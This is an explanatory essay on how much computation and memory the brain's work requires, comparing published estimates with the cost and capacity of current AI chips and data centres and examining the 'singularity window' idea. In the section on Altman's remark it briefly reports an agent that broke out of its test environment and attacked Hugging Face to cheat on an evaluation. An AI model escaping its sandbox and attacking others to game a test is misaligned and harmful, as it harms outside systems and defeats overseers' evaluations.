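| Human | 86 billion | 1 to 3 petabytes |

The report gives no figure for the zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons, because its authors found no reliable count of the synapses. The memory figures seem more consistent than the computing figures. The website and the full text both give 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse, but the website's FLOP/s figure for a mouse is at least fifty times the one in the text.

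All of these are requirements for copying a brain, and they depend on how much detail the copy includes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave a range of 5 × 10^15 to 10^28 bits for a human. The models behind the 2025 estimates are near the less detailed end. They leave out the lasting changes in synapses that learning produces, so a person simulated this way couldn't form new memories.

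### What a person has learned

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that counting synapses overstates the memory an AI needs by a factor of a hundred or more. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI. That estimate depends on a low figure for memory, since no gaming PC has close to 100 terabytes.

The estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains a hundred times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on as any person knows. One person's knowledge of this kind would then fit into a gigabyte. Evidence from brain scans and brain injuries suggests to Byrnes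 that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge. For the whole cortex, that gives

100 gigabytes ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 gigabytes, or about 10^11 bits.

This total of about 10^11 bits is a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses. As a check, Byrnes notes that someone would reach the same total by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems to him, if anything, too high.

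The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) had reached a much lower figure in 1986. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and then took memory tests. By comparing their scores with what guessing would achieve, he calculated that they had retained around one or two bits for each second of study. Over a lifetime, this adds up to roughly 10^9 bits, or a little over 100 megabytes. But these tests measure how well people recall or recognise particular things, and miss most of what goes into a skill such as riding a bicycle or understanding speech in a noisy room. Landauer's figure is therefore probably too low for everything a person has learned.

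Byrnes's figure has a different weakness, as it rests on two guesses about GPT-3. A commenter on the essay objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything needed for human-level language ability. The hardest part of the question is how much storage that ability takes. The rest of the cortex might also hold far more, as knowledge of sights, sounds and movements. Byrnes answers that AI models already recognise speech, pick out objects in images and control robots at least decently, and that each of these models probably compresses to less than a gigabyte. But decent performance at these tasks is still some way short of human performance.

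In June 2024, Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte per book, that is 9 gigabytes of text, or perhaps 3 gigabytes after compression. The compressed text alone would be more than twenty times Landauer's total for an ordinary person.

Schons writes that more recent language models surpass people in many cognitive tasks, and cites estimates of around 10^12 parameters for GPT-4 and GPT-5. At one byte per parameter, that is about a terabyte, or between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual figure for the brain. These models also store far more facts than any person knows, which takes up some of that terabyte. This is good evidence that a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without 100 terabytes of memory, even if it can't yet do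 all of it.

### Why the brain would have more storage than it uses

The two kinds of estimate can both be right. Byrnes gives the example of a network with 10^11 parameters, all set at random, that is then trained on a single word. The network can store an enormous amount of information, but it has learned almost nothing.

Some of the brain's extra storage may be duplication. The first stage of the visual cortex consists of many small patches, each handling a small part of the field of view. If they all detect edges, each has to learn to do it separately. A convolutional network learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere, so it needs far fewer numbers to store the same knowledge. Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for the other four-fifths of the cortex. But a synapse computes as well as stores information, so if the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it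 may need a thousand synapses to hold it. Other copies may exist because neurons are unreliable and sometimes die.

Spare capacity may also help with learning. Byrnes suggests that a learner keeps track of a huge number of possible patterns, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. The wrong ones are no longer needed after training. This would explain why AI developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

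How much memory an AI needs therefore depends on whether it is still learning. A system that only applies what it learned in training has to store that knowledge, plus some working space. One that keeps learning on the job, as people do, may need much of the spare capacity too. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning, so the 100-gigabyte estimate may be too low. He replies that the cortex probably changes only when something unexpected happens, and that the unlikely guesses matter for fewer than 1% of the spikes that reach synapses. A compact store could then handle the rest, though nobody has tested this.

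The commenter who questioned the GPT-3 comparison thinks the capacity matters more than the content, and cites a mathematical theory of infinitely large neural networks. Byrnes pointed out that researchers can calculate how such a network would behave without infinite memory, so perhaps a compressed network could learn just as well. The commenter replied that this method, which saves memory by doing much more arithmetic, is impractical for large amounts of data because the work grows with the square of the number of training examples.

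For a system that learns in training and then stays fixed, between 10 gigabytes and a few terabytes seems a reasonable guess. The case for 100 terabytes is stronger if the system must learn as quickly and from as little experience as a person does.

### Reading the memory in time

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it to spikes, so the brain never has to fetch it from elsewhere. Most computers keep their data in separate memory chips, and the processor has to wait for it to arrive. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. According to the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, GPUs from about 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. They therefore had to do around a thousand operations with each byte to run at full speed.

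Whether 10^12 bytes a second is enough depends on how much memory has to be read. At that rate, a processor can read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times a second. Byrnes considers a hundred readings a second very likely to be enough. He guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, so even ten readings a second would allow three per thought. Reading 100 terabytes once would take a hundred seconds, so a machine that had to read that much for each thought would be far too slow.

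People don't seem to search their whole memory each time they think. Byrnes imagines someone who sees nothing special in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from eighth grade, when the resemblance becomes obvious. If the brain compared the painting with everything it had stored, the person wouldn't need the hint. Most memories must therefore be inactive until another thought leads to them, and a computer that worked the same way would need to read only a small part of its memory at a time.

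### Sparse brains and dense chips

Cannell thinks Byrnes has misjudged what a GPU can do. The brain's activity and connections are both sparse, meaning most neurons are silent at any moment and each connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, in which it multiplies one complete table of numbers by another. If most of the numbers are zeros, it still spends time multiplying them.

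Cannell accepts that about 10^14 spikes reach the brain's synapses each second, which at one FLOP per spike is 10^14 FLOP/s. But even within a small region of cortex, at least nine out of ten possible connections don't exist. Writing the connections out as full tables would therefore take at least ten entries for each real synapse. Recalculating them a hundred times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, comes to

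10^14 synapses × 10 × 100 per second = 10^17 FLOP/s,

which is a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

Memory bandwidth causes a second problem. When a GPU multiplies two large tables, it can use each number it fetches many times. A GPU simulating a single brain would have only one set of signals to process at each moment, so it would fetch the strength of a synapse and use it only once. Cannell estimates that this requires reading about one byte for each FLOP. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the GPU would have to read 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times more than it can. Companies that run chatbots reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so that the GPU uses each number it fetches for many conversations. A developer could do the same with many copies of a human-level AI, so a thousand copies might need much less than a thousand times the hardware of one.

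Byrnes's low estimate of memory seems to solve the bandwidth problem, because there would be far less to read. Cannell answers that a circuit can't be both compact and quick to use. A compact network has to use nearly all of its parameters to answer any question, whereas a large, sparse one can use only the few that matter, much as a reader can use an index to find one page. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they reduce the computation it has to do, and compressing its knowledge will require more arithmetic.

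Byrnes tests this by comparing GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language and similar knowledge. If Cannell is right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP. Byrnes takes these areas to be a tenth of the cortex, and the cortex to do the equivalent of 10^14 FLOP/s. Over the 0.3 seconds of a thought, they would use

10^14 FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 s = 3 × 10^12 FLOP.

Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. If that is roughly equivalent to one thought, the compact network does less arithmetic than the sparse brain. Cannell replied with a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3, which made them about equal. He also pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3. He thinks the brain's extra synapses make up for its lack of training data, while AI developers use more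 text to make up for not having enough memory.

By then the disagreement was no longer mainly about chips. Byrnes thinks it is coherent, but mostly wrong, to say that people learn from little data because their brains are so large. He thinks they can do so because of how the brain learns. Neither side can show from the hardware figures that its explanation is right.

Cannell's calculation is a strong objection to running a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain on GPUs, but a weaker one to an AI that does the same work in another way. Byrnes points out that if the brain represents an idea by the firing of a particular group of neurons, a programmer could give the idea a serial number instead. Language models, which are dense and run on ordinary accelerators, also show that a machine can do much of what the brain's language areas do without copying their wiring. Still, Byrnes lowered his confidence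 a little after hearing Cannell's criticisms, and he lists a need for 10 to 100 terabytes of memory as one of the likelier ways his estimate could be badly wrong.

Better hardware and software could also reduce the problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, updating neurons and synapses only when a spike arrives could cut a simulation's computation by a factor of roughly 100, though tracking the spikes can use up the savings when a dense network is very active. Engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips that work this way and keep memory close to the processors, as the brain does. One of the largest such systems, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth as many as the brain.

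### Comparing the brain with computers by communication

The benchmark behind AI Impacts' comparison of the brain with supercomputers counts traversed edges per second, or TEPS. For the brain, that means spikes reaching synapses. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, multiplies

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

Researchers had found it too hard to measure how often synapses pass on a signal, so this estimate uses how often neurons fire instead. Sequoia, the best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, managed 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second (TEPS). By this estimate, the brain was between about one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

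Grace calculated that moving information around as fast as the brain does, measured in TEPS (traversed edges per second), would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at 2015 prices. AI Impacts estimated that storing the brain's information would cost at most seven cents an hour, using ordinary data storage at $30 a terabyte.

Grace then estimated when the communication would cost $100 an hour, about what a well-paid person earns. She had earlier guessed that TEPS would become ten times cheaper every four years, a guess she called "fairly wild". At that rate, the price would take seven to fourteen years to fall by the required factor of between 47 and 1,700, reaching $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. If enough hardware meant human-level AI, machines should then be replacing well-paid people.

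### Arithmetic has improved faster than communication

Zanichelli and colleagues report how quickly different parts of computers have improved over the past two decades. Small differences in the two-year rates compound into very large differences in total improvement.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over twenty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 110 times |
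| Interconnect bandwidth (between chips) | 1.4 times | 29 times |

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and did 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that does about 42,000 times as many FLOP/s but has only 540 times as much memory. Memory per FLOP/s fell from a quarter of a byte on the Earth Simulator to about 0.003 bytes on El Capitan.

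If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, it takes 0.1 to 1 byte of memory for each FLOP/s. The old machine had roughly that balance, but El Capitan has far too little memory for its speed. If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes is enough, however, matching the brain takes only 0.0001 bytes for each FLOP/s, and El Capitan has thirty times more memory than it needs for its speed. A computer's FLOP/s alone therefore doesn't show whether it has too little memory or more than enough.

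In the largest brain simulation so far, a team led by Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, modelled all 86 billion neurons in the human brain on a supercomputer with 14,012 GPUs. According to Schons, simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, or 120 times as long as real time, because data moved too slowly between the GPUs. The model was also simple, with about 600 synapses per neuron, while Schons's best guess for the real number is 2,000.

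The growth rates also cast doubt on the assumption in Grace's forecast that the price of TEPS falls tenfold every four years. Interconnect bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.4 every two years, so it takes nearly fourteen years to grow tenfold. If the price of TEPS improved only that fast, the price of matching the brain's communication would fall to $100 an hour between about 2038 and 2059. Prices may well fall faster, because chips can get cheaper without getting faster and engineers can find ways to send less data between them.

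## Whether today's computers reach these figures

Premise 3 of the argument is that existing computers have enough computing power and memory to do the brain's work. Whether that is true depends on which estimate is right and on whether "a computer" means one chip, a building full of chips, or as much hardware as an employer could rent for the cost of a worker.

### One accelerator

The B200 is an accelerator made by NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) covers a machine that contains eight of them. Dividing by eight gives, for each chip,

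- 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers,
- 180 gigabytes of memory,
- 8 × 10^12 bytes a second of memory bandwidth, and
- a maximum of about 1.8 kilowatts, including the chip's share of the rest of the machine.

Nebius, a company that rents out chips, lists a B200 in its *AI Cloud pricing* at $8.50 an hour without a long-term commitment. At that price, the estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work imply the following costs.

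| Requirement | Number of B200s | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 (using 0.2% of it) | $8.50 | 1.8 kW |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 (using 22% of it) | $8.50 | 1.8 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 23 | $196 | 41 kW |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 222,000 | $1.9 million | 400 MW |
| 10^10 bytes | 1 (using 6% of it) | $8.50 | 1.8 kW |
| 10^12 bytes | 6 | $51 | 11 kW |
| 10^14 bytes | 556 | $4,700 | 1 MW |
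| 10^15 bytes | 5,556 | $47,000 | 10 MW |

A machine needs enough computing power and enough memory, so whichever requires more chips determines how many it needs. Suppose the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s and a petabyte of memory. One chip could do the arithmetic, but holding the data would take 5,556 chips, and the work would use only 0.004% of their combined computing power. If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes is enough, a single B200 meets both requirements. Computing power is the tighter limit only on the highest estimates. The 222,000 chips that supply 10^21 FLOP/s also hold 40 petabytes, far more than anyone thinks the brain's work needs.

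Bandwidth is less of a problem than memory. A B200 can read its entire memory 44 times a second. Each extra chip brings its own bandwidth, so a machine with enough memory can read all of it at the same rate, whatever its size. That allows about 13 readings in the 0.3 seconds that Byrnes allots to a thought. A simulation that had to read everything a thousand times a second would need 23 times as many chips. Data moves more slowly between chips. NVIDIA lists the B200's rate for this as 1.8 × 10^12 bytes a second, less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, and traffic between GPUs is what slowed the Fudan brain simulation.

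The B200's 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s is its speed on 8-bit numbers. On 32-bit numbers it does only 7.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so reaching 10^15 would take fourteen chips. Eight bits are probably enough, given Carlsmith's finding that a synapse stores about five bits or fewer. NVIDIA also advertises a "sparse" speed twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern the chip can skip. The brain's inactive synapses follow no such pattern, so the lower, "dense" speed of 4.5 × 10^15 is the fairer measure. Real programs run slower than that, but a B200 at a quarter of its dense speed would still do 10^15 FLOP/s.

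Newer chips have made the imbalance worse. According to NVIDIA, its latest accelerator, Rubin, does 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and has 288 gigabytes of memory. It is nearly four times as fast as the B200 but has only 1.6 times the memory. Storing a petabyte would still take about 3,500 Rubin chips.

A B200 and its share of the machine use up to 1,800 watts, 90 times the brain's 20 watts. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s and four copies of an AI could share the chip, each would use about 450 watts, or 22 times as much as a brain. This power use hardly affects the price, because at seven cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for only about 13 cents of the $8.50.

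### A data centre, and all the AI chips in the world

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, measures large collections of chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100, the NVIDIA accelerator that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

The largest known AI data centre is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at roughly $35 billion and its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It was still the largest in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which estimated the power capacity of its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.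 By January 2026, the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so the memory rows below assume 80 gigabytes for each one. An H100 has that much memory, and a B200 has almost exactly that much per H100-equivalent. The table shows how many brains' worth of each resource there would be.

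| Each brain's work takes | New Carlisle | World's stock, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 140 million | 3 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.4 million | 30 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 14,000 | 300,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 | 30 |
| 10^10 bytes | 5.6 million | 120 million |
| 10^12 bytes | 56,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10^14 bytes | 560 | 12,000 |
| 10^15 bytes | 56 | 1,200 |

So at least one existing data centre has enough arithmetic capacity and memory even for Dettmers's figure of 10^21, though it may not move data between its chips fast enough to use them all on one mind. On that estimate, the $35 billion data centre would do the work of one person. On Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, it has enough arithmetic capacity for 1.4 million people, at a capital cost of $25,000 each.

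According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock of AI chips grew at that rate through 2026, it would end the year at about 38 million H100-equivalents. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that stock could match the brains of about 75 million people, or a little under 1% of everyone alive, if it were used for nothing else.

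### When hardware parity arrives

"Hardware parity" is the point at which a computer has the computing power and memory estimated to be enough to do what the brain does. It has no single date, because a building full of chips can reach it long before a single chip does, and a machine that reaches it may still cost more than a human worker.

For 10^15 FLOP/s, all of these dates have passed. NVIDIA's DGX-1, a machine with eight V100 chips, reached that figure in about 2017. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give its launch price as $183,000 in 2023 money. Spread over three years of constant use, that is $7 an hour before electricity, so by this measure the hardware cost less than most workers in rich countries. A single chip didn't reach 10^15 FLOP/s until the H100, about six years later. Other estimates give different dates, and sometimes put them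 in a different order.

| Requirement | One chip | One site | Rent below $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | About 2023 | By 2017 | Passed |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Not yet (Rubin has about a sixth) | By 2024 | Not yet ($196) |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | Not yet (Rubin has 1/57,000) | Between mid-2025 and late 2026 | Not yet ($1.9 million) |
| 10^12 bytes | Not yet (Rubin has over a quarter) | By 2024 | Passed |
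| 10^15 bytes | Not yet (Rubin has 1/3,500) | By 2024 | Not yet ($47,000) |

The date when a single site reaches 10^21 comes from Epoch AI's list of record holders. Reaching it takes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI lists the record in June 2025 as 300,000.

AI Impacts calls hardware "human-level" when it does as many computations as a brain for no more than a person costs. In 2017, it gave a 30% chance that this had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040, and 25% that it would happen later. These odds relied heavily on its estimate from communication, which puts the brain at 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Today, $100 an hour rents eleven B200s, which together do about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is five times the bottom of the range and a seventh of the top, so it is still unclear, nine years later, whether human-level hardware exists by this definition.

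### Running many copies from one set of weights

The rents for large memories are based on a machine running only one mind. Cannell, who thinks an AI needs about as much memory as a brain, points out that a machine that can hold one such mind can run many copies of it. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network needs about a thousand GPUs, because each GPU has roughly a thousandth of the necessary memory and bandwidth. But each GPU can do about as much arithmetic as a brain, so a thousand of them could run about a thousand copies, using around a megawatt in total, or a kilowatt per copy.

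This works because the copies can share one set of weights, the stored numbers that correspond to synapse strengths, just as a chatbot's users all share one set. A B200 can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it can apply each weight to the signals of hundreds of copies before reading the next.

Suppose a mind has 100 terabytes of weights and needs 10^15 FLOP/s. The smallest machine that can hold the weights has 556 B200s and rents for about $4,700 an hour, so a single copy would cost that much to run. But copies can share the weights, so the cost of each further copy depends on the arithmetic it needs. The machine does 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 2,500 copies at $1.90 an hour each. The cost per copy falls below $25 an hour once there are about 190 copies.

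Sharing has limits even when the copies are identical, because each copy still needs its own working memory. Storing one byte for the current state of every neuron takes 86 gigabytes per copy, or 215 terabytes for 2,500 copies. The machine would then need about 1,750 chips, and the price per copy would rise to about $6 an hour. Sharing also doesn't make any single copy think faster. Cannell argues that a million GPUs would run about a million copies at ordinary speed, but could not run one copy a thousand times faster.

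It fails altogether if each copy learns separately, as people do. Once every copy has changed its weights in its own way, each needs its own 100 terabytes and its own 556 chips, and the price goes back up to $4,700 an hour. If learning changes only 1% of the weights, a copy could store just the changes. They would take a terabyte, or about $51 an hour, plus a record of which weights had changed.

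Developers could instead feed every copy's experience into one shared set of weights. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this would make each experience less useful. A cook can improve a soufflé recipe after every attempt, but a hundred copies cooking at once would all use the same bad recipe before any of them could improve it. The copies would also stay the same, while an economy needs people who have learned different jobs. One set of weights might be large enough to cover every job. If not, separate weights for a thousand professions, at 100 terabytes each, would take 100 petabytes, nearly twice the memory estimated above for New Carlisle.

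So a brain-sized memory makes the first copy expensive but need not make a workforce expensive.

### The case that hardware is 100,000 times too expensive

In a 2023 entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had studied possible replacements for the transistor. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for what people cost or less. They calculated their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, including a 16% chance that running the equivalent of a person would cost less than $25 an hour.

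They start from figures of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and raise them by about five orders of magnitude. Three of these are for the complexity of neurons, mainly because Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to imitate one. The other two are there because a neuron could fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, computes each time whether to do so, even though it usually stays silent. This gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They then assume that an H100 does 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work and would rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale:

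10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s × $2.50 = $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that FLOP/s per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. If that continued for fifteen years, hardware would become about 38 times cheaper. That is an improvement of less than two orders of magnitude, and they thought five were necessary.

They considered energy an even harder problem. A million H100s, enough for 10^21 FLOP/s, would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour. A hundred million AIs that each drew a gigawatt would use 10^17 watts, about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better transistors couldn't close the gap, because physics limits how sharply any transistor of the present kind can switch off at room temperature. They were therefore nearly certain that AGI could become as cheap as people by 2043 only if it needed far less computation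 than they thought the brain performed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't know how likely that was. Engineers have struggled to match muscles and photosynthesis, so the first AGIs might be much less efficient than brains. But an AI in a call centre wouldn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, which a human worker's brain keeps running during a call. They gave a 10% chance to each of ten bands of computing power, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. They combined these with their odds for cheaper hardware, which were 50% for roughly a tenfold improvement and 40% for a hundredfold one. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour add up to 16%.

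Ten of those sixteen percentage points come from the lowest band. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and giving the lowest band 50% instead of 10% would raise the chance for this step above one half. The two positions only partly conflict, because Carlsmith asks what would suffice for the right program, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask what the first AGIs will actually use. Still, most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism about running costs comes from that 10%, and only a little from their forecast for chips.

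### Replies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Multiplying the whole estimate by 100 to account for how often neurons compute is less justified than it seems, because Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 already covers models that update every neuron at least a thousand times a second. The multiplication also assumes that the work at every synapse has to be repeated along with each neuron's update.

Christiano, who had advised on Carlsmith's study, argued that the high figure is hard to reconcile with what AI can already do. If it were right, matching the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. Yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks, and Christiano knew of none on which it seemed a million times behind. The high figure would also imply that GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about a thousand neurons, roughly three times as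 many as a roundworm has.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that software is sometimes far more efficient than biology, which their lower bands allow for, but then the brain's 10^20 FLOP/s would be a poor guide to what an AI needs. They also denied that their argument requires a precise simulation of neurons. Christiano couldn't see how they had reached so high an estimate without requiring one, since they measured a neuron's complexity by the computation needed to imitate it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had also pointed out that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, far more than it would need to store one number. Christiano replied that synapses do many things besides computing.

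There is also a physical objection. A 16-bit operation erases at least 16 bits, and Landauer's principle sets the energy cost of each at about 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 10^20 FLOP/s, that comes to

10^20 × 16 × 3 × 10^-21 ≈ 5 watts,

or a quarter of the brain's power. At 10^21, it is about 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. The top of their range is therefore impossible if the brain erases as much information per operation as a computer must. As with Carlsmith's limit method, the brain may not work that way, but living cells would have to be extraordinarily efficient even to reach the bottom of the range.

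Christiano's broadest objection was to multiplying ten probabilities. Suppose five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above average. The chance that all five are is about 3%, but the chance that their *sum* is above average is 50%, because a high value can make up for a low one. Many of the ten steps work like this. A war might delay AI without preventing it, and better software could make up for slow progress in chips. This is a strong reason to distrust the 0.4%. It is a weaker objection to the 16%, as Christiano acknowledged, because that calculation lets efficient software make up for expensive hardware.

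### What prices have done since 2023

In May 2023, the lowest cloud price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could find for an H100 was $4.76 an hour. Rents then fell, but demand for AI has since pushed them back up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that chips for rent without a contract had sold out. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for large-scale use was about right.

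Newer chips provide only a little more computing power per dollar at current rents. The H100 at $4.76 an hour gave about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent, and the B200 at $8.50 gives 5.3 × 10^14. That is an improvement of about 27% in three and a half years, roughly what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected in one year. These are two different companies' advertised prices, and customers who accept conditions pay much less. For example, Nebius rents out B200s from $0.99 an hour if it can take them back when demand rises.

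Even if the hardware needed to match a worker rents for less than the worker's wage, scarcity may raise the rent once the software exists. If one chip could do work worth $100 an hour, companies would compete for chips and drive the rent up towards $100 until manufacturers could make enough of them.

The computation needed for a given task has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Chip prices can explain only a small part of that, so most of it must come from smaller models and more efficient ways of running them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected three or four of their five orders of magnitude to come from needing less computation, if they came at all. Epoch AI's figures are for particular test scores, and a model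 that matches an older one on a test may still be far from doing a person's whole job.

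## What the "singularity window" is and whether its reasoning holds

Hardware matched the brain's computing power years ago if Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is right. On the highest estimates, only the largest data centres match it, and they have only just done so. The "singularity window" is the idea that human-level AI could arrive at any moment because the hardware is ready. No published work seems to make the full argument under that name, so it is reconstructed here from the work of several writers.

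The reasoning starts with an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine as intelligent as a person before hardware was as powerful as a brain. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter described the next step, writing that optimists believed a single computer would match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind".

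In the same year, the blogger Aspden (2012) argued that the hardware was already good enough. The largest processors had about 10^9 transistors, five orders of magnitude fewer than the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. But a processor's clock ticks about a million times in the time the fastest neurons take to fire once, so one part of a chip can do the work of many synapses in turn. This speed makes up for the shortage of transistors in arithmetic but not in memory, because the 10^14 synapse strengths still have to be stored somewhere.

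The argument's last step is the claim that only an idea is missing. The 2021 essay *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* identifies this idea as an understanding of how mammalian brains work.

Someone who says that we are in a singularity window could mean three different things.

| Name | Claim | What opens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range window | Hardware has entered the range of estimates but has not passed the top | Computers reach the lowest plausible estimate | Computers pass the highest |
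| Discovery window | Hardware suffices, so one discovery could bring human-level AI at any time | Computers reach the true requirement | Someone makes the discovery |
| Growth window | Computing power is growing unusually fast and must slow around 2030, so the chance per year is highest now | Growth speeds up | Growth slows down |

The discovery window is closest to what the phrase suggests. The other two are easier to defend, but they support weaker conclusions.

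### What Altman meant by "in the singularity"

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the remark with an incident the week before, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also wrote that we are in the singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent was still working on a task people had given it and OpenAI could still shut it down.

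Altman and Musk were talking about what AI does. Axios defines the singularity they mean as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. It adds that the full version, in which AI repeatedly builds more powerful successors with little human guidance, has not happened yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the word similarly. He writes in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that the world is in the "early stages of the singularity" because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes by itself.

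The word "singularity" is loose enough that Altman's own position has moved backwards. In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Tom Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek, 2026).

None of this depends on the brain's FLOP/s. Aspden could believe in 2012 that the hardware was ready even though no AI did anything Clark describes, and someone can agree with Altman without having an opinion about how much computing power a brain needs.

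### Hardware inside the range of estimates

AI Impacts worked out dates for a range window in 2017, using the price of hardware. It estimated how many FLOP/s a dollar must buy for a machine to compete with a person, and how many a dollar bought at the time. The waiting time is then

years to parity = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly improvement).

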